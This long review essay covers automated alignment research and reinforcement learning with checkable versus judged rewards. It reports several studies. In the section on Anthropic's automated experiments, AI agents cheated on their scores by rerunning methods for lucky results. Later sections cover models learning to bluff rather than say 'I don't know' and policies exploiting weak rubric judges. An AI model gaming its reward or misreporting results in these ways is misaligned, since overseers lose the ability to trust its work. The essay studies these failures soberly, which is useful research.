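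The best-ranked method improved scores on the hidden test for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in automated audits that played no part in choosing them. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent reran a method to get a lucky score. The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that the model can disguise from itself.

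In Anthropic's example, deception, agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and human proposals closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure reflects the best of about 150 attempts in each run. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only about 20%. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

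The checks for side effects were loose. A method failed if it clearly reduced general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions, but the checks could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. If the runs were independent and the true effect were zero, the chance of ten drops in ten runs would be about one in a thousand. The loss is probably real, and it is another case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem.

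Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was maximizing the score on the audit that had served as an independent test in the main experiments, so this result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

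### If the gradable part speeds up first

Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because success had a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Wen and colleagues are optimistic because time people use on well-specified problems is time taken from vaguer and riskier ideas, so agents that take over the well-specified work leave people free to pursue those ideas. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put measurable and unmeasurable work in separate jobs.

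Anthropic also hopes that agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects. Developers could then use it to train agents to judge tasks that people can't grade reliably, such as planning a research project. It would be hard to know whether this had worked, because the experiment could compute its score only with correct labels. For a system that no human can check, there would be no such labels, and so no value of C for the formula.

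Even if no problem is neglected, a developer could misjudge whether a new model is safe. Before deploying the model, the developer has to combine many pieces of evidence into one judgment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this step could fail even if every study were sound, because the studies may share assumptions. Suppose the chance that a model is safe starts at even odds, and each of ten favourable studies is three times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds become 59,049 to 1. If all ten rest on one doubtful assumption and amount to a single study, the odds are 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the model is unsafe. Agents can multiply the number of studies very cheaply, and copies of one model are likely to share assumptions. Producing measurable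 results faster could therefore make a developer more confident without making the model much safer.

Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than general ability, for which feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because training each one took about 30 minutes and a fixed set of tests scored the results. But some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, and others may be so new or rare that nobody has written a test for them.

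Counting papers would help a little to show whether alignment research is shifting toward measurable problems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* catalogues the field's research agendas and papers in a public spreadsheet. Somebody could label each agenda by whether its results have an agreed test and repeat the count every year. A falling share for untested work would not prove neglect, because AI agents could multiply the measurable papers while people did as much of the other work as before. The number of people and hours devoted to untested work would be more informative. So would a record of how often serious misbehaviour in deployed models was of a kind that no existing test covered. If that proportion rose while test scores improved, the tests would be becoming a worse measure of the problem.

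Another approach is to measure the agents' judgment directly. The UK researchers suggest two kinds of stand-in task with known answers. The first uses questions that experts can judge but other people can't, so a developer can see whether a method helps non-experts reach the experts' verdict. The second uses research finished after a model's training data ends, and the model has to continue the project without knowing how it came out. If successive models improved quickly at coding experiments but slowly at these tasks, that would be good evidence of a widening gap. Both kinds of task are limited to questions that somebody eventually settled, and the alignment questions that matter most may be ones that nobody has been able to settle.

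### Turning judgment into a score

Leike proposes a more direct way to make the remaining work measurable. Researchers would write a rubric (a list of criteria for good work), let agents optimize for it, see how they cheated, and rewrite it until it was hard to exploit. This requires people who can recognize bad research. Leike expects that to become harder as models surpass their supervisors, and says it would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". A reader replied to the post that research involves judgment throughout, not just in a few steps that a rubric could cover. For example, an agent writing ordinary research code also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention.

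The UK researchers propose a more unusual way to judge a large body of research. Periodically, an agent would produce a few new studies that capture what the whole collection taught. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its accuracy would be the first agent's score. People would have far less to read, and a program could compute the score without human judgment. But the score measures faithfulness to the original papers, so an agent could get a perfect score while repeating a mistake they all share.

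## What training on checkable answers carries over to other work

Reinforcement learning gives a language model no signal about skills its developers don't reward, so it can improve those skills only through transfer. Developers have used RLVR mainly for mathematics and code, but people also use the resulting models to write emails, plan trips and ask for advice. Several experiments have measured how much of the training carries over to such work, and whether it does any harm.

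### One training step

Put the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 in random order to form a four-digit number. What is the chance that the number is odd? This is one of the training problems that Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, gave their models. The reference answer is 3/4, because three of the four digits are odd. One step of RLVR on this problem runs as follows:

1. The model writes a response, drawing each word at random according to its current probabilities, and puts its final answer in a box.
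2. A program compares the boxed answer with 3/4 and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The training algorithm compares this reward with the reward it expected.
4. If the result was better than expected, the algorithm changes the model's internal numbers to make the response more likely. If it was worse, the algorithm makes the response less likely.

In symbols, the algorithm moves the internal numbers θ in the direction

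(r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. The reward is r, and b is its expected value.

One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same problem several times and uses the average reward as b. If three of eight answers are right, b is 0.375, so each right answer gets a push of +0.625 and each wrong one a push of −0.375. If all eight are wrong, every push is zero and the model doesn't change. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all eight answers wrong about two-thirds of the time, so it learns slowly from problems that are too hard for it.

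The program checks only the boxed answer, but the training update changes the probability of every word in the response. The model may therefore also pick up habits such as planning its steps, checking its work and stopping when it has finished, some of which could help with other tasks. Bad habits that accompany right answers also become more likely.

With a reward model, only the second step changes. The model scores the whole response, so it can rate a reply to a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. But its score is only a prediction of what people would prefer, never an exact check.

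### One model, two rewards

Ordinary mathematics models and ordinary chat models are trained on different prompts and with different rewards, so comparing them can't show which of the two caused a difference. Yin and colleagues varied prompts and rewards separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Each run in their main comparison used 5,000 prompts and the same optimizer, and took about three hours on eight processors. One model, Math-RLVR, was trained on competition problems, with a program checking its answers. Another, Chat-RM, was trained on everyday requests, only 4.4% of them about mathematics or statistics, with a reward model that scored responses without a reference answer.

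The table shows results on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and the harder AIME), one set of short programming tasks (HumanEval) and two sets of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). Scores on the open-ended sets are based on how often an AI judge preferred the model's response to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Test | Base model | Math-RLVR | Chat-RM | Math-RLVR's gain as a share of Chat-RM's |
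|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 108% |
| AIME | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 165% |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 103% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |

Math training raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9-point gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, its gain was 71% of the gain from chat training. Chat training transferred much more fully to mathematics. The math-trained model, Math-RLVR, clearly led the chat-trained model only on AIME, and the two were almost level on MATH500 and HumanEval.

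One reason may be that the base model could already do most of the mathematics. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested a different base model on grade-school word problems. It solved 56% in one attempt, but given 16 attempts, it solved 94% to 97% at least once. Training made it more consistent at something it could already do. If this also holds for Qwen, many kinds of training that reward careful answers would improve its mathematics.

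Yin and colleagues also changed the reward while keeping the prompts the same. Replacing the program with the reward model raised AlpacaEval only from 29.9 to 34.3 with mathematics problems, but from 35.1 to 47.8 with questions from many subjects, mostly scientific. The reward model helped most when the prompts let responses differ in more than the final answer. More checkable data made little difference. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size trained on 230,000 questions with reference answers, scored 30.3.

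The runs also give a rough estimate of how much a mathematics problem helps conversation compared with a chat prompt. A model trained on 1,000 chat prompts scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval, while Math-RLVR scored 29.9 after training on 5,000 mathematics problems for four times as many steps. Each mathematics problem therefore helped less than a fifth as much as a chat prompt. In the invented laboratory described earlier, where t is the amount of other work that a unit of checkable work also does, this would put t below 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the best split is about 69 units of checkable work to 31 of other work, so the laboratory should favor checkable work but still do a good deal of other work.

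But in that experiment, training on mathematics problems did not carry over to chat. The Qwen model learned nearly as much mathematics from chat prompts as from mathematics problems, so a developer who wanted a good all-round model of this size would have done best to train mostly on chat.

### How much of the gain is transfer?

The 45% figure fell sharply when the starting model was already an assistant. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Math training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1, so math training produced only 17% of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, the share was 6%. Llama's math scores also rose less than Qwen's, so the training recipe may have suited Llama less well.

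The length of the Qwen answers helps explain the difference. About a quarter of the base model's answers on Arena-Hard ran until they hit the length limit, and after math training only 3% did. Much of the apparent transfer was probably the model learning to answer a question and then stop, which an instruction-trained model already does. Developers commonly teach a model to follow instructions before they apply RLVR, so the Llama figures better indicate how much RLVR usually improves conversation.

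The 71% on Arena-Hard probably also overstates transfer, because some of the gain may have come from getting better at mathematics and code. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) note in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that the second version of Arena-Hard has a high proportion of both, and the first version, which Yin and colleagues used, may be similar.

An AI model, rather than a person, judged the responses in Yin and colleagues' main comparison, and it may share biases with the reward model, such as favoring longer and more heavily formatted answers. Chat-RM's typical AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens long, while responses from the models trained with a program were about 440. After Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, Chat-RM still led by 77.0 to 62.8. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but with smaller gaps.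 Chat-RM's lead over Math-RLVR fell from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Chat training does seem to be better for chat, but how much better is uncertain. The 45% can't be recalculated with the second judge because Gemini didn't score the base model.

All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and each gave a single reply without reasoning at length first. A reward model may do about as well as a checking program on school-competition mathematics, but it is unlikely to on research problems, where a persuasive wrong proof can fool a specialist.

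### Results from other models

Bhaskar and colleagues compared several well-known math-trained models with models they had trained on chat with a reward model. The math-trained models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average on tests of chat and creative writing. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Yin and colleagues, since the models also differed in their data and training methods. Several of the math-trained models had learned through supervised training to copy a stronger model's written solutions.

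Copying and RLVR can have opposite effects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems. One imitated a stronger model's solutions, and the other got a reward for each correct answer.

| Average score on four tests each | Before training | After copying solutions | After RLVR |
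|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and medical questions | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports 60.0 for RLVR on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists there average 51.0. Training the model to copy mathematics solutions halved its score on tasks that need little reasoning, while RLVR raised that score slightly. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that, after math-only training, RLVR damages other skills less than copying does, but that the gains outside mathematics are limited. So when a model gets worse at conversation after training on mathematics, the cause may be copying rather than RLVR.

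But these twelve tests all have definite answers, even the ones the researchers call "non-reasoning", and none involve essays, advice or stories. They show that RLVR on mathematics helps with other checkable work. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0, similar to the small chat gains of the Llama model.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a much larger model, the open, trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Partial credit lets the model learn even when all eight attempts fail, because some failures score higher than others.

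The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks, four of which appeared after the researchers had collected the training tasks. On SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete systems over several hours, it succeeded 5 times in 20, up from 1, although nothing in its training took nearly as long. Mehta and colleagues compared its work with the original model's on the same tasks and found that the original usually had the knowledge it needed but dropped a requirement, broke a feature or tested only the cases its own code already handled. They conclude that training improved "a way of finishing work" and added little knowledge.

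This habit could plausibly help outside programming, for instance in an office task with a long list of requirements. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, without any software engineering, raised a coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Both experiments come from Surge AI, which trained the models on its own collections of tasks and so has an interest in the result. The newer experiment tested only coding, so it doesn't show whether a model that learns to finish programming tasks writes a better report.

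### Guessing and sameness

RLVR makes models less willing to say "I don't know." The usual reward gives that response 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on mathematics competition problems and then asked them questions with no answer, such as word problems with a key fact missing. One model declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. All four became less willing to decline, including on a set of factual questions. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) similarly find that when models are rewarded for a verdict that nobody checks, they learn to bluff if bluffing earns more reward on average than an honest attempt.

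Shi and colleagues remedied this by replacing just 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding only "I don't know" on those. The model then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8%. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which were absent from its training, up from 9% after ordinary RLVR. Its accuracy fell five points on grade-school mathematics and seven on a competition exam. Shi and colleagues checked for lost accuracy only on mathematics, so the model may also have started to decline factual questions that it could have answered.

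It is less clear whether RLVR makes models state more falsehoods in general. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates on three tests for models trained either with large-scale reinforcement learning or by copying long reasoning examples. On HaluEval, one of the three, Huan and colleagues' model improved from 35.7 to 40.7 after RLVR but fell to about 2 or 3 after copying solutions, so copying may account for some of the increase in hallucination. The measurements are also hard to interpret because a model that attempts more questions will give more right answers and more wrong ones. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that many reported gains from RLVR come partly from models answering questions they would previously have declined, and that several gains shrink or disappear under fair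 comparisons.

Training can also make a model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from each of 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish every stage of training, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Models that first copied examples and trained on preferences kept only 34% or 38% after the same kind of reinforcement learning. Nearly all of that loss came in the earlier stages. The reinforcement learning stage changed variety by about five points or less, raising it in one line of models and lowering it in the other.

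The creative writing results bear most directly on the claim that checkable training ruins prose. An AI judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but those stories were 63% less varied. The models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept the variety, and the judge preferred their stories about half the time, so their writing had neither improved nor got worse.

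RLVR may still reduce variety among solutions to the problems it trains on. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models by how many problems they solved at least once in a given number of attempts. RLVR models did better with few attempts, but with 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems on one mathematics test. Yin and colleagues found no such reversal on three AIME exams combined, up to 32 attempts. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model overtook Math-RLVR, but by only two problems out of 30. A loss of variety would matter most for systems like AlphaEvolve, which try many solutions and keep the best.

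### The GPT-5.2 episode

In January 2026, a participant in an OpenAI town hall for developers raised complaints that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read". According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman, the company's chief executive, agreed. He said OpenAI had decided, "for good reason", to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth, "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

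The admission clearly supports critics of drift, but it can be read two ways. OpenAI may have put its staff, computing power and data into other things, so that writing got less attention than it had in GPT-4.5. Or training on checkable tasks may itself have made the prose worse. In the first case, developers can invest more in writing and leave RLVR unchanged. In the second, they have to change RLVR or repair the writing afterwards.

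The experiments mostly suggest that training on checkable answers neglects other skills rather than damaging them. Math training improved the Qwen models' conversation and barely changed the Llama model's, and reinforcement learning alone barely changed Olmo's story-writing. GPT-5, a family that included reasoning models, also fits this pattern. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called it clearly superior to earlier OpenAI models at creative writing when it came out in August 2025. That is one columnist's opinion, but it would be odd if reasoning training inevitably made prose worse and GPT-5 was unaffected.

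There is also some evidence that math training can undo part of what a model has learned about conversation. Yin and colleagues gave their chat-trained model a second round of training on mathematics, with the program checking its answers. Its AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score stayed about the same. Repeating another configuration changed its AlpacaEval score by only 1.5 points, so the nine-point drop is probably real. A second round on questions from many subjects hardly changed the score. Doing the mathematics first and the chat second gave 48.8 on AlpacaEval, lower than chat training alone. Even after the second round on mathematics, the chat-trained model still wrote far better replies than one that never had chat training.

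The damage is worse when developers use a program to reward the writing itself. *RLMR* (2025) trained models on creative writing and found that rewarding only whether the text met stated constraints "severely harms writing quality". A story can contain the required words and still be dull. OpenAI has not published what rewards it used for GPT-5.2's writing, so rewards of this kind could have contributed, but nothing in Altman's account suggests it.

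Altman also didn't say that OpenAI chose reasoning and coding because they are easy to check. The company may have expected customers to pay more for them. GPT-5.2's announcement featured spreadsheets, presentations and code, all of which businesses buy. The episode is good evidence that effort on checkable skills can displace effort on writing, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for a worker with limited hours, but weaker evidence that checkability caused the choice.

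### One curve or two

If the gap is mostly due to neglect, it should close once developers work on the neglected skills. Some people at the AI companies think the gap hardly exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, calls a stall in AI progress unlikely. It states that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for work on existential risk, disputed this the same month, arguing that skills whose results can't be verified follow a lower curve.

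Anthropic's claim covers only capabilities that the company can measure, so a skill nobody knows how to measure could never appear as an exception. Its "open-ended" tasks, which have no clear specification and leave the engineer unsure what the answer looks like, are also easier to check than the name suggests. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Although the solution couldn't have been written down beforehand, it was easy to check whether the jobs still crashed. Claude's success rate on such tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

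Research judgment is a better test of Ord's claim. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared the two choices. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The 13-point improvement is about twice the statistical error. But Anthropic points out that these were moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% result is weak evidence of how the models would compare with people at their best.

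By contrast, when Anthropic asked models to make a training program run faster, with a fixed goal and a timer, the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in eleven months. Speedups and percentages of won comparisons are measured on different scales, so these numbers don't show whether the two skills follow the same curve.

Anthropic says that "large performance gaps persist" in how well Claude chooses goals, so it agrees with Ord that judgment currently lags. They disagree about how it will improve. If judgment trails by a fixed delay, say a year, it will reach today's level of coding skill a year after coding did, and Anthropic's forecasts need only a small correction. If it improves more slowly, the gap will widen. A few months of results from AI judges aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

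The Qwen experiment is a small example of both curves in one model. Math-RLVR's AlpacaEval score was 27.2 after five passes through the training problems, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen, so it had nearly stopped improving. Chat-RM scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 at the same points. Conversation stayed on the lower curve only when the model was trained on mathematics, and the same base model kept improving at it when trained with a reward for conversation, even an inexact one.

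## Training on work that has no exact checker

For open-ended work such as writing, developers have mostly relied on reward models, but a model trained this way tends to learn to produce outputs that its reward model overrates. Since 2025 researchers have looked for a more reliable training signal, often by borrowing parts of RLVR. If they succeed, developers can spread training across more kinds of work, and drift toward easily checked tasks will do less harm.

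### Choosing the better answer

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose between answers. The training uses existing datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. A program shows the model both responses in random order, the model reasons about them and boxes A or B, and the program checks the letter.

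In one example, the model compares two answers to a question about how to prepare a cup of herb tea. Answer A says to boil the water in a saucepan and strain out the herbs, while Answer B uses a teapot and suggests honey. The sample response favors Answer A because it sticks to the question, repeats this in its conclusion, and then boxes B. The instructions asked for a number in one place and a letter in another, which may explain the mismatch. The program checks only the letter, so if B were the preferred answer, it would have rewarded an argument for A.

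The main test used a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length before answering. It averaged 32.7 on seven open-ended benchmarks before this training, 37.5 after training with a reward model and 40.8 after the multiple-choice training. Nearly half of the 3.3-point advantage over the reward model came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval. For a model without built-in reasoning, multiple-choice training beat reward-model training by only 0.5 points. The preference data alone don't explain the gain, because a standard method that makes the preferred responses more likely reached only 33.8 with the same pairs.

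When Zhang and colleagues trained only on multiple-choice questions, the model's responses became very short, unsurprisingly, since a single letter earned the reward. They fixed this by adding ordinary prompts, a twentieth of the full set, and scoring the replies with a reward model, so the method still needs an inexact reward to keep responses from becoming too short. The multiple-choice program checks the letter exactly, but only against a recorded preference.

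### Matching parts of a good answer

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, keep the writing task and have a program compare the response with good reference texts. Before training, a language model lists the points that a response should cover and picks one- or two-word keywords for each point from the reference. It also writes a few short programs that check style, such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score, and computing it during training requires no language model.

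For each point, the content score is

length of the longest run of keywords in the same order in both texts / number of keywords in whichever text has more

The run may skip over other keywords. One test prompt is "Did Facebook corporation change its name?" Suppose the reference keywords, invented for this example, are "Meta Platforms", "October 2021" and "metaverse", in that order. A response that uses each keyword once in that order scores 1. A response that uses each one twice has six keywords, of which three match, so it scores 0.5. The false answer "No, Facebook did not become Meta Platforms in October 2021 to build the metaverse" also scores 1, because the program ignores the word "not".

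On this prompt, the model trained on keywords answered correctly, while one trained with a reward model gave the wrong answer, that the company had not changed its name. Across five open-ended benchmarks, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 31.1 with this method and 28.8 with a reward model. A model trained only to imitate 100,000 reference answers averaged 30.5, so the method's advantage over imitation is small. Preparing 10,000 prompts cost about $21, and the scoring added 0.7% to the training time, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

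The order rule mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the percentage of keywords that appeared anywhere in the response, the model padded its answers to include more of them, and the average fell to 17.8, below the 18.1 average with no content reward.

Their most useful result on drift compares training mixtures. Trained on 10,000 mathematics problems with an exact checker, the small Qwen model averaged 51.9 on mathematics and 22.6 on open-ended tasks. When they replaced half of the problems with open-ended prompts and rewarded those by keywords and style, the mathematics score stayed at 51.9 and the open-ended score rose to 30.7. Training entirely on open-ended prompts raised the open-ended score by only another 0.4. A small model may get most of its gain from the first few thousand problems, so a laboratory near the limit of what its model can learn might have to give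 up some mathematics to improve on open-ended tasks. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of training with lists of criteria, describes a similar finding, that combining exact rewards for closed questions with criteria for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lets a judge model score a response without reducing it to a letter or a set of keywords. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used a strong language model, usually guided by a reference answer, to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Each criterion has a weight of 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it is about avoiding a common mistake. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the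 total weight.

In an invented example, the rubric for the prompt "My father has had a headache for three days. Should we worry?" might give credit for naming the signs that need urgent care (essential), asking what medicines he takes (important), suggesting a headache diary (optional) and avoiding a confident diagnosis (common mistake). A reply that does everything except ask about medicines earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a looser version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric but gives one overall grade.

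They tested this version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The trained model scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge graded from 1 to 10 with no rubric. The score was 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer but no rubric, and 32.0% when it had a rubric written without a reference. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the judge something specific to look for, whether a reference answer or a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the main results, so the model could have gained partly by learning what this judge overrates.

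A later study, also from Scale AI, suggests that this is a serious problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and again with a stronger judge. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb.

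The weak judge's scores kept rising after the model had stopped improving. HealthBench scores for the medical run peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of what it had gained. In 36% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in the rest it accepted a related topic in place of the precise claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

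The rubric caused a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. After medical training with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it.

| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
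|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Criteria met by including something carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem within a single answer, with completeness as the measured task. The evidence is limited because each setting had one training run and the panel consisted of models, although the panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

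*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that randomly leaves out some of a rubric's criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Dropping criteria should make any one of them harder to exploit, but it can't reward conciseness if the rubric doesn't include it.

### Grading an application in stages

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, combine a rubric with checks on whether the work functions at all. Their task is to write a small interactive web application from a request in plain language. The training environment scores each attempt as follows:

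1. If the response does not contain a usable web page, or the code has serious errors, the reward is 0.
2. If the code looks sound but would fail when run, the reward is 0.1.
3. Otherwise the reward starts at 1 and loses something for each unmet requirement, but always stays above 0.2.

The size of each deduction depends on how important the requirement is and how badly the application fails it. In the worked example, the request is for a poker game in which the player names the rank of a hand before a timer runs out and the application tracks accuracy. A pipeline of prompts turns the request into 17 requirements. The application's one fault is that it counts a round as answered only if the player was right, so accuracy shows 100% after the first correct answer, no matter how many rounds the player gets wrong. The penalty is 0.12, so the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.904.

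The environment also identifies the lines of code that probably caused each fault. If an attempt scores below its group's average, training penalizes those lines three times as heavily as the rest. If it scores above average, training reinforces those lines slightly less than the rest.

Jin and colleagues tested the parts separately on a model with 124 billion parameters, using a benchmark called MiniAppBench. The model passed 26.85% of tasks before reinforcement learning and 27.00% after training with a reward of 1 for a perfect application and 0 for anything else. Training with the graded reward instead raised the pass rate to 33.00%, and adding the fault locations raised it to 41.25%. The graded reward helps for the same reason as the partial credit in Mehta and colleagues' programming tasks. Scores on five tests of other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, rose slightly,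 but the pass rate for applications in the "tools" category fell from 31.58% to 24.14%.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code without running it, so it can only predict whether an application will fail at run time. A less obvious weakness is that Jin and colleagues have a language model rewrite each request before training to make it more precise. They instruct it to remove or play down words such as "creative", "beautiful" and "rich animation" unless the user explicitly requires them, because such words lead the model being trained to interpret the task differently in different attempts. This makes the scores easier to compare but removes part of what the user wanted. The penalties have a similar effect. A missing core feature lowers the reward by 0.28 and a minor flaw in presentation by 0.016, so the reward does little to encourage applications that are pleasant to use.

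### When exact checkers err

RLVR's checkers for mathematics and code also make mistakes, although people often contrast RLVR with these methods as if they did not. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that such errors are common. An answer-checking program may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

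Software tests more often make the opposite mistake of passing incorrect code. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, are exact but not fully valid. For 28.5% of sampled tasks, an attacker with repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

The two kinds of error weaken the training signal in the same way if they occur at random. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ₋, where ρ₋ is the rate of false rejections. A wrong answer earns one with probability ρ₊, the rate of false acceptances. Because the algorithm learns from the difference between the two, the strength of the signal is

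J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

With a perfect checker, J is 1. At 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 it teaches the model to be wrong. Here are three checkers from the review, with J worked out from their error rates:

| Checker for mathematics | False rejections | False acceptances | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| General language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
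| Specialized reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Training can work even when many rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, while training with correct rewards brought it to 75.9%. Other models are less robust, and a Llama model's performance collapsed when the rewards on 30% of the questions were reversed.

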